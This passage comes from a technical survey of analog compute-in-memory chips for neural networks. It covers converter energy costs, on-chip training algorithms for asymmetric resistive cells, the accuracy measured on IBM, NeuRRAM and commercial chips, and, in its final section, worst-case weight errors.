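### Do the corrections use up the energy advantage?

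*Memristor Technologies for Dynamic Vision Sensors* (2026) argues that the converters could cancel the energy and area advantages of computing in memory. In ISAAC, the ReRAM design mentioned earlier, the circuits around the arrays use about half of a tile's energy, and the ADCs are the largest part. If ADCs alone took half, one more bit of resolution in the noise-limited range would raise a tile's total energy 2.5 times, and reading everything four times to halve the read noise would quadruple it. A tenfold energy advantage over digital hardware would then fall to fourfold or less.

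The table lists the price of each remedy. The last column matters most for this argument, because a chip pays it with every input.

| Remedy | Cost when writing | Extra cells | Extra work for every input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verify every weight | about 10 cycles per weight | none | none |
| SWIM | about a tenth of those cycles, plus accuracy tests | none | none |
| Hadamard verification | fewer rounds, plus digital decoding | none | none |
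| Mackin and colleagues' split | four cells to write per weight | twice as many as one pair | longer pulses for the high-value pair |
| n equal cells | n times as many writes | n times as many | n times the current, or n conversions |
| Bit slices | one write per slice | one per slice | one conversion per slice |
| n averaged reads | none | none | n reads and n conversions |
| Magnetic cells with a lookup table | one measurement per cell and state, and fine-tuning for each chip | none | none |
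| Sensitive layer in digital circuits | none | ordinary digital memory | digital arithmetic for that layer |

Writing weights carefully adds little to the energy use of a chip that rarely changes its network. At the upper end of the circuit figures in *HARP*, a read takes about 35 pJ, so 29 rounds take roughly 1,000 pJ per cell. Using a cell once during inference takes about 0.003 pJ of converter energy, if 256 rows share an 8-bit conversion. Writing the cell therefore takes as much energy as about 300,000 uses. ResNet-50 uses each cell about 500 times per image, so inference would take that much converter energy after about 600 images. Writing takes a larger share of the energy if the chip has to reload its arrays constantly, as it does when a model is too large to fit.

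Inference doesn't need very fine converters. The unmodified ViT-B/16 gained almost nothing beyond 6 bits, so designers can usually stay in the range where an extra bit adds little overhead. Changes to the architecture can lower the requirement further. *Investigating Energy Bounds of Analog Compute-in-Memory with Local Normalization* describes a design that needs 1.5 to 6 fewer ADC bits than the conventional one it was compared with.

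The argument is strongest against slicing and repeated reads, which multiply the number of analog-to-digital conversions, and weak against more accurate weight writing and better cells. For an ordinary inference chip, it makes sense to try all the write-time remedies before adding columns or ADC bits.

How much speed and energy efficiency analog chips can give up for accuracy also depends on how fast and efficient digital chips are. *Closing the accuracy gap between analog and digital AI*, a post about Mackin and colleagues' study, says the speed and energy savings begin to matter once analog chips match digital accuracy. It cites an earlier result of 280 times the speed and a hundredth of the energy of the best graphics processors of the time, but acknowledges that digital chips keep improving.

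## What goes wrong when the network is trained on the chip itself?

On-chip training lets a network adapt to the faults of its own chip, but the pulses that change the weights also introduce errors. A pulse that raises a weight and one that lowers it rarely cancel, so the random up-and-down updates of ordinary training push weights away from the values that fit the data. In simulation, algorithms that accumulate the updates separately before applying them to the weights remove most of this error. Experiments on real arrays have so far used small networks and simple tasks.

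### How pulses change a weight

After each training example, every weight should change by −α × δ × x, where x is the input on the weight's row, δ is the error the backward pass delivers to its column, and α is the learning rate. For an N × N matrix, a digital processor needs about N² multiplications to compute these changes, but an array can make them all at once. *In-memory Training on Analog Devices with Limited Conductance States* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual scheme. The chip sends random pulses along the rows and columns, more often where the input or the error is larger. A cell changes by one step only when a row pulse and a column pulse coincide. If a row carries a pulse in 50% of the time slots and a column in 20%, they coincide in about 10% of the slots, so on average the number of steps is proportional to x × δ.

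The controller doesn't check each weight after writing it, because write-verify would be too slow for weights that change throughout training. Three faults in the cells therefore go uncorrected.

The first problem is write nonlinearity, in which the change in conductance from each pulse depends on the cell's present conductance. A cell near the top of its range barely responds to another upward pulse.

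The second problem is asymmetry. Starting from the same conductance, an upward pulse and a downward pulse change it by different amounts. In *Dynamic Symmetric Point Tracking*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2026) trace this to the physics of the cells. Forming a filament in ReRAM is a different process from breaking one, and crystallizing PCM is different from making it amorphous.

The third problem is that cells have too few states. Li, Wu and colleagues define the number of states in a cell as its full range divided by its smallest step. A cell that spans −1 to 1 in steps of 0.01 has 200 states, while ReRAM cells usually have about 16. When training requires a change smaller than one step, the cell either changes by a full step or doesn't change at all.

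The size of the step each pulse produces also varies at random. *Analog In-memory Training on General Non-ideal Resistive Elements* (Wu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) reports a variation between pulses of 5 to 100% of the average step, depending on the type of cell. The response curve differs from cell to cell.

### The pull towards the symmetric point

Suppose an upward pulse adds 0.01(1 − w) to a weight w, and a downward pulse subtracts 0.01(1 + w). The table shows the effect of one pulse of each kind.

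| Weight | Upward step | Downward step | Weight after one up and one down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.882 |
| 0.6 | 0.004 | 0.016 | 0.588 |
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.010 | −0.0001 |
| −0.6 | 0.016 | 0.004 | −0.588 |

An upward pulse and a downward pulse should cancel, but in this cell each pair moves the weight towards zero. Zero is the cell's symmetric point, the value at which the upward and downward steps are equal. Thirty-five pairs would take the weight from 0.6 to about 0.3.

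Training applies many such pairs, because even when a weight has its best value, the gradient is positive for some examples and negative for others, and only its average is zero. An example with gradient g changes the cell above by −αg − α|g|w. The first term is ordinary training. The second always moves the weight towards zero, because |g| is never negative.

Suppose the best weight for the data is w = 0.6, the average gradient is w − 0.6, and the average size of g is 0.5. The weight settles at w = 0.4, where (w − 0.6) + 0.5w = 0. Lowering the learning rate α doesn't help, because it multiplies both terms. Wu, Xiao and colleagues show that this is equivalent to penalising weights far from the symmetric point. The penalty grows with the noise in the gradient and shrinks as the cell's range gets wider.

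In a real array, noise does worse damage than shrinking the weights uniformly. Each cell has its own symmetric point, so identical noise pushes neighbouring weights to different values (Rasch, Carta and colleagues, 2024, *Fast and robust analog in-memory deep neural network training*).

Averaging the gradient over many images before each update reduces the noise. In *Gradient Decomposition Methods for Training Neural Networks With Non-ideal Synaptic Devices*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) simulated a small digit classifier with imperfect cells. It reached 50.9% accuracy when the weights changed after every image and 86.5% when each change used the average gradient from 128 images. The same network reached 96.5% in software, so averaging alone left a gap of 10 points.

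### A second array for the gradient

Tayfun Gokmen and Wilfried Haensch's *Algorithm for Training Neural Networks on Resistive Device Arrays* (2019) proposes the Tiki-Taka algorithm, which uses one array for the weights and another for the gradient.

1. Before training, the controller finds the symmetric point of every cell in the gradient array and copies it to a reference cell. The circuit subtracts the reference, so a cell at its symmetric point reads as zero.
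2. For each example, the forward and backward passes use the weight array, but the update pulses go to the gradient array.
3. At intervals, the chip reads part of the gradient array and sends pulses to the weight array in proportion to the readings.

Once the weights are right, the gradients average zero, so the gradient array should also read zero. Noise pulls the array toward zero too, so the noise no longer works against the training data. The weight array's cells are still asymmetric, but they receive fewer and less noisy changes.

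Wu, Xiao and colleagues explain this as residual learning, in which the network computes with W + γP, where W is the weight array, P is the second array and γ is a fixed scale. If the best weight is 0.6, W is 0.5 and γ is 0.5, P should settle at (0.6 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.2. As the readings of P move W towards 0.6, the target for P falls to zero. *Towards Exact Gradient-based Training on Analog In-memory Computing* (2024) had earlier covered cells whose steps change linearly with the weight, as in the example above. Wu, Xiao and colleagues proved that the method converges for a much wider class of response curves. The proof assumes a bowl-shaped loss with a single minimum, which deep networks don't have, so the method has to be tested on them in simulation.

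The table gives their simulated accuracies for fine-tuning image classifiers, which is easier than training from scratch.

| Network and data set | Digital training | Pulses applied directly to the weights | Tiki-Taka |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 95.43% | 84.47% | 94.81% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 81.12% | 68.98% | 76.17% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 96.57% | 94.36% | 96.34% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 83.98% | 79.88% | 80.80% |

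Tiki-Taka recovers nearly all the loss on CIFAR-10 but leaves 3 to 5 points on CIFAR-100.

Gokmen and Haensch note that the algorithm doesn't directly suit PCM, because it needs cells that can be adjusted in small steps in both directions, and that it can't prevent cells from saturating. *Neural Network Training with Asymmetric Crosspoint Elements* (2022) treats the asymmetry as a useful feature, by analogy with energy in classical mechanics, and modifies the algorithm so that it needs half the hardware.

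### When the reference is wrong

Tiki-Taka depends on accurate references. In a simulation by Wu, Xiao and colleagues, moving the symmetric point from 0.1 to 0.3 without correcting the reference made Tiki-Taka perform worse than direct updates.

Finding the symmetric point takes many pulses. The standard method alternates upward and downward pulses until the cell's conductance settles. Xiao, Li and colleagues simulated this on a 512 × 512 ReRAM array with a step of 0.001 and needed more than 2,000 pulses to estimate the average symmetric point to within 1%. The number of pulses is roughly inversely proportional to the step, so cells with smaller steps, which are better for training, take longer to calibrate.

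Later versions of Tiki-Taka reduce this dependence. The second version, TTv2, adds the readings of the gradient array to a digital buffer and sends the weight cell one pulse each time the total crosses a threshold. *Implementation of offset corrected AGAD algorithm on 130-nm CMOS technology–based RRAM array* (Lee, Solomon and colleagues, 2026) reports that this cut the number of states required from about 1,000 to tens. But Rasch, Carta and colleagues found that reference errors of a few percent still lowered TTv2's accuracy significantly.

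The first remedy, the chopper, reverses the sign of the incoming gradient from time to time and reverses it back after reading. Suppose the true signal is −0.1 and the reference error adds 0.3. Every reading is then 0.2, which moves the weight the wrong way. With the signal reversed, the reading is 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4, which digital logic turns into −0.4. The two phases add up to 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2, twice the true signal, because the error cancels. With the chopper, training tolerates reference errors of up to about 25%, although large errors slow the learning.

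The second remedy, AGAD, keeps a running average of each gradient cell's recent readings in digital memory and uses that average as the reference. It needs no reference array and works with both symmetric and asymmetric cells.

E-RIDER, from Xiao, Li and colleagues, combines a running estimate of the symmetric point with residual learning. They simulated the digit classifier LeNet-5 on ReRAM with only four or five states and drew the symmetric points at random.

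| Average and spread of the symmetric points | TTv2 | AGAD | E-RIDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0.05 | 75.19% | 90.81% | 93.75% |
| 0.4 and 1.0 | 67.08% | 86.54% | 88.02% |

Tracking the symmetric point during training accounts for most of the improvement, since AGAD does it too. These accuracies are still low for handwritten digits because of the shortage of states.

Lee, Solomon and colleagues ran AGAD on a real hafnium-oxide ReRAM array, the first hardware test of the algorithm. The task was to learn a set of target weights, not to classify data, and the array reached a loss of 0.005. The experiment confirms that the updates go in the right direction on real cells with imperfect references. Each cell used four transistors and took up about four times the area of a one-transistor cell.

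### Several arrays for cells with few states

A cell with few states can't hold a precise weight, however well the algorithm handles asymmetry. With ten states, Li, Wu and colleagues found that the first version of Tiki-Taka reached only 78.65% on handwritten digits. They therefore spread each weight over several arrays, each counting for less than the one before:

weight = W₀ + γW₁ + γ²W₂ + …

To store 0.6 in cells that span −1 to 1 in steps of 0.5, with γ = 0.25, the first array holds 0.5. The second also holds 0.5, which is scaled by γ to 0.125 and brings the total to 0.625. The third holds −0.5, which is scaled by γ² to −0.031 and brings the total to 0.594. The error falls from 0.1 to 0.025 to 0.006.

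Bit slicing also splits each weight across several arrays, but it stores a finished network. Here the weights are still changing, and nobody verifies the cells. Li, Wu and colleagues send the gradient only to the last array, which makes the finest corrections. After many steps, they use its contents to update the array before it, and so on up to the first. Each array stays fixed while the finer ones adjust to it, so no array's target changes too fast for it to follow.

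The table compares simulated accuracies. Digital accumulation computes the gradient outside the arrays. LeNet-5 was trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small images of clothing. ResNet-34 was trained on the other data sets, with only its later layers on analog arrays.

| Data set and states | Tiki-Taka | TTv2 | Several arrays | Digital accumulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, 4 states | 10.01% | 47.51% | 75.11% (6 arrays) | 75.61% |
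| CIFAR-10, 4 states | 11.65% | 87.43% | 92.02% (6 arrays) | 93.31% |
| CIFAR-100, 4 states | 9.75% | 11.28% | 69.63% (8 arrays) | 70.25% |
| CIFAR-100, 16 states | 26.69% | 65.17% | 72.20% (8 arrays) | 73.16% |

With enough arrays, the method's accuracy comes within about 1.3 points of that of digital accumulation. More arrays don't always help. On CIFAR-10 with four states, eight arrays reached 90.65%, a lower accuracy than six arrays. The method needs six or eight times as many cells, plus an amplifier to scale each column. Li, Wu and colleagues estimate that an update takes less than 96 nanoseconds, over 30 times faster than with digital accumulation, but they have not yet tested the method on hardware.

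### Keeping the gradient digital

In digital accumulation, also called mixed-precision training, the arrays compute only the matrix products. The processor adds up the gradients exactly and uses a buffer to store any change too small for a pulse. If one pulse changes a cell's weight by 0.01 and training produces four updates of 0.003, the buffer reaches 0.012, the controller sends one pulse, and 0.002 stays in the buffer.

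Researchers disagree about whether large models need this. Rasch, Carta and colleagues object that the N² digital operations take away much of the speed gained by analog hardware, and they estimate that their in-memory algorithms run about a hundred times faster. In *Making Analog Training Scale* (2026), Wu, Gokmen and colleagues argue that transformers need the precision because the gradients of different examples largely cancel, so a small rounding error can be larger than their sum. If two examples contribute +10.0 and −9.9, the true sum is 0.1, and a 1% error in either term is about as large as that sum.

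By far the largest simulations covered here trained language models with 6.8 to 123.6 million parameters from scratch, using a model of measured electrochemical cells. With an earlier mixed-precision recipe, the loss stayed near 10.8, the same as guessing uniformly among about 50,000 tokens. Three changes fixed this: the Adam optimizer, converter ranges that follow the signal, and a better scaling of weights to conductances.

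On the largest model in that comparison, analog training reached a loss of 4.87, against 4.55 for digital training, so the analog model's perplexity was about 38% higher. Loss fell with the number of parameters N as N^−0.231 for analog training and N^−0.238 for digital training, so the ratio of analog to digital loss grows by only about 1.6% for each tenfold increase in size.

These results show that the training works, but not that it saves energy. The simulated chip used 16-bit DACs and 9-bit ADCs, and Wu, Gokmen and colleagues did not model how much energy these converters would use. Each of the main runs used a single random seed. On present evidence, digital accumulation is the safer choice for accuracy, because nobody has shown that in-memory accumulation can train a language model from scratch at this scale.

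### Better cells and simpler learning rules

Cells with small, even steps would make much of this machinery unnecessary. Electrochemical memory comes closest. *In situ Parallel Training of Analog Neural Network Using Electrochemical Random-Access Memory* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) describes cells that switch linearly across hundreds of states. Li, Wu and colleagues list obstacles including a complicated three-terminal structure, unstable materials and poor compatibility with standard chip manufacturing.

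ReRAM is easier to make. Falcone and colleagues built a model from the pulse responses of their 32 cells, including the variation. In simulated training with AGAD, fully connected and recurrent networks came close to software accuracy. *An Emerging NVM-Based On-Chip Training Architecture with Non-Ideality Mitigation* also reports near-ideal accuracy with highly asymmetric cells, using its own algorithm.

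In the usual backward pass, faulty weights in later layers distort the signal that earlier layers receive. Dupuis, Renaudineau and colleagues (2026), in *Local learning with imperfect analog synapses*, avoid this by training one convolutional layer at a time, with no backward pass through the others. They assign a group of the layer's output channels to each class, and the layer learns to produce more spatial detail, such as edges and textures, in the group for the correct class.

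The method needs only the direction of each weight change. In software tests with every step the same size, it reached 83.26% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while ordinary backpropagation fell from 86.28% to 60.65%. Dupuis and colleagues then simulated training on SVHN, a data set of house-number photographs, by replaying pulse responses measured on 1,189 PCM cells and 1,268 filamentary ReRAM cells.

| Cells | Layer-by-layer training | Backpropagation |
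|---|---|---|
| PCM | 82.5%, with 6.4 pulses per cell | 82.2%, with 378 pulses per cell |
| ReRAM | 84.9% | 31.5% |

Using 59 times fewer pulses also wears the cells less. But that reduction is relative to backpropagation that applies fixed pulses directly to the weights, so it doesn't show an advantage over Tiki-Taka or digital accumulation.

### Learning around a chip's own faults

The main reliability benefit of training on the chip is that it accounts for the chip's faults without anyone having to measure them. In the clearest experiment, Li, Belkin and colleagues (2018) trained a two-layer digit classifier on 7,992 cells of a 128 × 64 hafnium-oxide array (*Efficient and self-adaptive in-situ learning in multilayer memristor neural networks*). About 11% of the cells did not respond to pulses, and the training algorithm had no information about which ones.

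After 80,000 training images, the network correctly classified 91.71% of 10,000 test images of only 8 × 8 pixels. During training, its accuracy stayed 2 to 4% below that of a simulated array without defects. The experiment avoided the worst of the update problem because software computed the gradients and two pulses updated each cell. The first pulse reset the cell, and the second set its conductance through the gate voltage of its transistor.

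In a simulation based on the same cells, the network still scored above 60% with half of its cells stuck at low conductance. When Li, Belkin and colleagues loaded weights trained in software, accuracy fell quickly as the number of stuck cells rose. A network trained in place can adjust its working weights to compensate for stuck ones. Cells stuck at high conductance did much more harm, as they do in inference. A larger simulated network, on a 1,024 × 512 array with the same share of cells stuck (11%), reached 97.3% accuracy.

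Like chip-in-the-loop training, training in place has to run separately on every chip, but it can continue after deployment, when drift has changed the weights. Li, Belkin and colleagues found that further training can compensate for such changes. However, the cells have to withstand the additional writes and hold the new values.

Cells that accept small, frequent changes may not hold a value for years. *Building a Memory Hierarchy for Analog Compute-in-Memory through Device–Algorithm Co-Optimization* (Kim, 2026) proposes using two kinds of cell on one chip, one for training and the other for inference.

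## What accuracy have manufactured chips reached?

The best manufactured chips have come close to digital accuracy on networks of up to 45 million weights, usually after noise training. Two language models with about 8 billion weights each lost much more accuracy on the flash chips that Feng and colleagues used. Companies that sell analog chips mostly publish speed and energy figures.

The table lists the main results, newest first.

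| Chip and year | Cells | Network | Task | Digital accuracy | Chip accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster of 16 chips, 2026 | flash | Llama-3-8B | school mathematics | 74.8% | 51.2% |
| Cluster of 16 chips, 2026 | flash | LLaDA-8B | school mathematics | 70.2% | 62.8% |
| IBM ALBERT chip, 2025 | PCM | ALBERT, 7.1 million weights | seven language tests | reference | 1.8% lower on average |
| IBM speech chips, 2023 | PCM | RNN-T, 45 million weights | transcribing speech | reference | slightly lower |
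| IBM 64-core chip, 2022 | PCM | image classifier, 1.87 million weights | CIFAR-10 | 93.67% | 92.81% |
| NeuRRAM, 2022 | ReRAM | image classifier | CIFAR-10 | similar, with 4-bit weights | 85.7% |
| Joshi and colleagues' chip, 2019 | PCM | ResNet-32, 361,722 weights | CIFAR-10 | 93.87% | 93.75% |

### A language model on one chip

*Demonstration of transformer-based ALBERT model on a 14nm analog AI inference chip*, published in 2025, reports the best result so far for a transformer. IBM's researchers stored ALBERT's 7.1 million weights in 28.3 million PCM cells on a single chip, using four cells per weight. They ran seven tasks from GLUE, a standard set of language tests. Average accuracy was 1.8% below the floating-point model's, and several tasks showed no loss. Noise training raised accuracy by 4.4%, so without it the gap would have been about 6%.

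ALBERT is a demanding test for its size. Rasch and colleagues describe it as structurally identical to BERT, except that all 12 layers share one set of weights. Sharing makes the model small enough to fit on one chip, but the chip then applies every wrong weight 12 times to each input.

Drift lowered the chip's accuracy by roughly 5% over 30 days. Recalibrating the chip cut that loss to less than 1%.

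The PCM arrays probably ran only part of the model, since designers generally use digital circuits for attention. IBM's speech chip, made in the same 14-nanometre process, has no digital processor. If the ALBERT chip has the same design, a computer outside the chip ran the attention step.

### Other silicon from 2026

Many other recent chips were tested on something other than a network's accuracy. Chik (2026), in *Chinese team’s brain-mimicking chip ‘up to 478 times faster than Nvidia GPU’*, reports on a Peking University chip that models brain structures. Maier (2026), in *Turning a Flaw into Feature*, discusses what appears to be the same chip, a 40-nanometre PCM design that reconstructs the folded surface of the cortex. Its designers asked whether drift could be useful in the calculation. The 478-fold speed-up applies to that one scientific task and is little evidence of how well such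 a chip would classify images.

*SK hynix and TetraMem collaborate on experimental chip to bolster energy efficiency* (Shilov, 2026) describes a ReRAM chip from the two companies and the University of Southern California. The proof-of-concept chip peaks at about 2.54 trillion operations per second (TOPS), and Shilov considers its full performance still unproven.

*A 28-nm FD-SOI CMOS Analog-IMC Core Based on PCM* (Zurla, Vignali and colleagues, 2026) describes a core that holds eight layers of 512 × 512 weights, about 2.1 million in total. Its main result is a 3.5-fold improvement in a measure that combines the number of weights, energy efficiency and area. *High Precision Close to Analog Programming of PCM Cells* measures how precisely a 28-nanometre STMicroelectronics chip stores weights and multiplies matrices. Its method adds up readings during write-verify to reduce the effect of read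 noise. These results matter for model accuracy but do not measure it directly.

Complete networks in new hardware can still be tiny. The memristor vision system in *Data-In-situ Computing with One-Pixel-Multiple-Memristor Architecture for Neuromorphic Sequential Vision* has 464 weights, in layers of 48 × 8 and 8 × 10. ALBERT has about 15,000 times as many. The system's cells were set between 100 and 200 µS, and the controller accepted errors of up to 6 µS, or 6% of that range, to keep writing to them reasonably fast.

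### IBM's two PCM chips from 2022 and 2023

The 64-core chip performs more of the computation on-chip than most research chips do, because it has digital logic beside each array. It stores 4,194,304 weights in about 16.8 million cells. Le Gallo and colleagues trained an image classifier with weight noise and ran it on the chip. The classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 92.81% with two cells per weight, 0.86 points below software, and 92.23% with one cell per weight. IBM Research believed 92.81% was the highest reported at the time for a chip of this kind.

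The analog chip still needs outside support. *Kernel Approximation using Analog In-Memory Computing* (2024) used the same chip for a different kind of machine learning, with a board that supplied power, cooling and reference voltages. A programmable chip on the board took commands from an ordinary computer. *The Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Analog In-Memory Computing* (2024) also ran some of its attacks on the analog chip, and the rest on a software model matched to it.

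IBM designed its speech chip for size instead, with 34 large PCM arrays and no digital cores. *An analog-AI chip for energy-efficient speech recognition and transcription* says that a marketable product would need digital cores. The chip can apply ReLU in its analog circuits, and a computer did the small remaining operations. A small keyword-spotting network, trained with noise, matched its software accuracy end to end.

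The larger test used RNN-T, a speech-transcription network with 45 million weights. It filled more than 140 million cells on five chips and came close to software accuracy without additional noise training. This fits the simulations described earlier, in which recurrent networks lost almost no accuracy even without adaptation. The ALBERT result followed two years later, using a network with a sixth as many weights but of a far more sensitive kind. IBM's newest design, built with Micron, stores its weights in flash.

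### NeuRRAM and later resistive chips

NeuRRAM, a 2022 research chip with 3 million ReRAM cells, ran several kinds of network, which its designers adapted with chip-in-the-loop training. It reached 99.0% accuracy on handwritten digits, 85.7% on CIFAR-10 and 84.7% on spoken commands, which the designers found comparable to software with 4-bit weights. Its CIFAR-10 score is about 7 points below that of the 64-core PCM chip, but the two chips ran different networks, so the gap does not show that ReRAM is worse than PCM.

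Later ReRAM work added on-chip learning. According to the review *Hafnium-Based Ferroelectric Post-Moore Electronics*, a chip with the STELLAR architecture started at 8.4% accuracy on handwritten test digits, about the level of guessing, and reached 92.3% after three stages of training. It used 1/35 as much energy as a system based on a digital accelerator. Software networks do much better on this task, so the main achievement is that the chip learned with its own peripheral circuits.

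### How well do simulations predict silicon?

Simulations predict the measured accuracy of small, noise-trained networks well. Le Gallo and colleagues simulated their 64-core chip with only weight errors and 8-bit rounding, and the simulated accuracy nearly matched the measured accuracy for both image classification and next-character prediction in text. They conclude that other nonlinear effects in the circuits mattered little. *Analogue in-memory computing coming of age*, a post about the chip, credits the chip's ADC calibration circuits with removing unwanted nonlinearity. All 64 cores reached an effective precision of 3 to 4 bits. This agrees with the 15% error in Rasch and colleagues' standard simulation, which is about the error that 4-bit rounding causes.

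The loss of 0.86 points is slightly smaller than the 1.28 points that Rasch and colleagues simulated for ResNet-32 after an hour. The networks differ, and the chip's use of two cells per weight probably helped.

ALBERT is the best available test on a harder network. In simulation, the retrained model lost 1.0 point after an hour and 2.7 points after a year, averaged over eight language tasks. On the real chip, the loss was 1.8% over seven tasks. If the simulated loss grows evenly with the logarithm of time, it rises by about 1.2 points between the first hour and the thirtieth day. The chip's loss from drift over 30 days, after recalibration, was below 1%. For this one model, then, the simulated initial loss and drift were both roughly the right size.

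An earlier simulation study suggested better prospects for transformers in general. *Toward Software-Equivalent Accuracy on Transformer-Based Deep Neural Networks With Analog Memory Devices* (Spoon, Tsai and colleagues, 2021) described a way for BERT to match software on the same language tests, using noise training and digital attention at 6-bit precision. But BERT is easier to run accurately than ALBERT. In Rasch and colleagues' simulations, it lost only 0.1 points in the first hour, a tenth of ALBERT's loss.

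Simulation is less accurate before anyone has measured the circuit. *Hardware-Aware Model Design and Training of Silicon-based Analog Neural Networks* compared flash arrays with the output of a standard tool for extracting stray capacitances from a chip layout. The tool ignored the capacitance between a cell's gate and the neighbouring row line, on the assumption that a metal layer in between shielded it. The shielding was incomplete, and the researchers needed a separate physical simulation to estimate the coupling. Even then, the simulated errors varied less than the measured ones, because the simulation left out differences between transistors. Calibrating a model to the real array doubled the precision with which the researchers could work out the stored weights.

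Simulated and measured accuracy therefore agree on the 64-core chip partly because the simulator was built from good error measurements. Such a simulator can predict the accuracy of the same kind of chip, but that doesn't show it can predict the accuracy of a new design.

### What a hardware result includes

Papers use "hardware" to describe quite different experiments. Joshi and colleagues used real cells but added up the products in software. *AnalogNets* (2021) tested small networks on a 90-nanometre PCM prototype with 512 × 2,048 cells, whose lines could only be addressed one after another. The test included the cells' real errors but could not include errors that appear when many rows are active at once, such as IR drop. The paper's energy figures came from a model of a different, 14-nanometre design.

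Some studies simulate the array instead of running the network on a chip. *A Dual‐Programmable 2M NOR Flash Architecture for Energy‐Efficient In‐Memory Computing* uses part of a convolutional network to extract features from CIFAR-10 images and maps only one fully connected layer to its flash cells. It simulates that layer using measured current tables or a device model. *Hydrogen‐Stabilized Self‐Rectifying Memristor Arrays for Reliable Multilevel Synapses in Transformer‐Based Keyword Spotting* measures how much its cells vary, then adds random errors of that size to a simulated transformer split over 32 × 32 arrays. This test accounts for cell variability but not for any errors the wires and converters would add.

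The flash chip in *Hardware-Aware Model Design and Training of Silicon-based Analog Neural Networks* has two arrays of 16 × 16 cells, enough for a network that classifies digit images of only 4 × 4 pixels. The paper's results on LeNet-5 and CIFAR-10 come from the calibrated model, not the chip.

Accuracy also depends on how long ago the weights were written. Joshi and colleagues measured their 93.75% within half a minute of writing them. The ALBERT chip's 30-day measurement is a much better guide to practical use, though a product would have to last for years.

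The weakest part of this evidence is the small number of chips tested. The ALBERT result comes from one chip. The RNN-T experiment used five, but only because the network did not fit on one, so it still tested a single copy. A manufacturer needs to know what fraction of chips would fall below an acceptable accuracy, and none of the results in the table measures that.

Simulations and manufactured chips also differ greatly in model size. Karfakis and Gupta simulated models with up to 14 billion parameters, while the chips that came close to software accuracy held at most 45 million weights. Feng and colleagues' flash cluster is the only hardware here in the same range as those simulations, and its loss of 23.6 points on Llama-3-8B is a reason for caution about running large models on real hardware. The loss does not contradict Karfakis and Gupta's results, because the cluster did not use their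 method and their accuracy figures for language models come from multiple-choice tests.

### Energy on the measured chips

The review *Advanced Design for High-Performance and AI Chips* reports that the speech chips' best energy efficiency was 12.40 TOPS per watt, or about 0.08 picojoules per operation. The chip that reached it held the most weights of the five, and efficiency seemed to rise with the number of weights on a chip. Shortening the longest input pulse would improve efficiency by another 25% without much harm to transcription. The figure excludes the digital cores that a product would need.

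The 64-core chip reaches 63.1 TOPS at 9.76 TOPS per watt when it computes each product in one pass. Le Gallo and colleagues measured its 92.81% accuracy in the four-pass mode, which reaches only 16.1 TOPS, so the chip's highest speed and highest accuracy come from different settings. If each pass takes the same energy, the four-pass mode runs at about 2.4 TOPS per watt.

### Commercial products in late 2026

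EnCharge AI's EN100, which grew out of research at Princeton, computes by adding up charge on capacitors. Peddie (2026), in *EnCharge brings analog compute to M.2*, reports a rating of more than 200 TOPS at about 8.25 watts, or roughly 24 TOPS per watt. The company's chief executive, Naveen Verma, cites 150 TOPS per watt for the matrix arithmetic alone, so the rest of the system takes most of the power. EnCharge announced the chip in May 2025 but has published no benchmarks, price or shipment figures, and has not said what number format the 200 TOPS refers to.

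Memory bandwidth may also limit the EN100. A language model with 7 billion parameters at 8 bits takes up 7 gigabytes. If the chip has to read all 7 gigabytes from its onboard memory for each token, at 68 gigabytes per second, it can produce at most about 10 tokens per second. This is the reloading problem of chips that cannot keep a whole model in their arrays, and faster analog arithmetic does not help with it.

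TetraMem stores weights in ReRAM. In May 2026, it announced that its 22-nanometre MLX200 chip had passed initial tests in silicon, and it planned to ship evaluation kits in the second half of the year. Synopsys' *Leveraging In-Memory Compute Technology to Run AI at the Edge* describes another 22-nanometre TetraMem chip, with 4 megabytes of ReRAM, as suited to voice and small vision models but not to large language models.

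The newer MLX300 uses a 12-nanometre process. Peddie (2026), in *TetraMem 12nm analog chip*, reported in October that TetraMem had just taped it out, or sent the finished design to the factory. The chip should hold up to 64 million 4-bit parameters, more than the speech network on IBM's five chips. Its efficiency of 50 to 80 TOPS per watt is a target, and its accuracy cannot be measured until the factory delivers the chips.

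Mythic computes in flash cells. Its chief executive, Taner Ozcelik, says in an interview with Harold (2026), in *Mythic and Videantis*, that matrix multiplication is 95% of the problem and that a digital partner, Videantis, will handle the other 5%. The companies talk of a potential 100-fold gain in efficiency over graphics processors. But if the digital 5% took as much energy as it does on a graphics processor, the total saving could not exceed 20-fold, even if the analog part used no energy.

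Accuracy figures for the current TetraMem and Mythic chips are hard to find, and EnCharge has published none for the EN100. A buyer can compare these products on claimed efficiency but would have to test accuracy on a sample. Outside researchers may soon be able to do more of this testing, at least for ReRAM. Jon Peddie Research's *Weebit Nano opens ReRAM silicon to researchers exploring in-memory AI* (2026) reports that the ReRAM developer Weebit Nano is offering its chips as a research platform.

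## How does a network behave in the worst case, by chance or under attack?

The most harmful pattern of weight errors can reduce a classifier's accuracy to zero, even if every error is within the write-verify tolerance. Such a pattern will almost never arise by chance. Manufacturers have more reason to worry about the worst 1% of chips, which can be much less accurate than average. An attacker can also alter the inputs to cause misclassifications. Analog noise makes such attacks harder, but in simulations most of this protection disappears once the attacker knows the hardware.

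### What an average hides

Researchers usually draw the cell errors at random many times and report the average accuracy, which doesn't show how badly the worst chip performs. Suppose every chip of one design scores 90%, while in another design 99 chips out of 100 score 90.8% and the last one scores 10%. Both designs average about 90%, but the second would be unsuitable for a car unless the bad chip had been found first.

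Fixed errors, such as programming errors, make accuracy vary the most from chip to chip. *The Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Analog In-Memory Computing* simulated IBM's 64-core PCM chip 1,000 times for each kind of noise, with each kind set to lower average accuracy by the same amount. Accuracy varied more between runs when the errors stayed fixed than when they changed from batch to batch.

An average over images also hides differences between them. Kodge, Roy and colleagues at Purdue University found that analog errors do the most harm to inputs for which a slight change sharply changes the loss, so a chip's extra mistakes are concentrated on those inputs.

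### Searching for the most harmful errors

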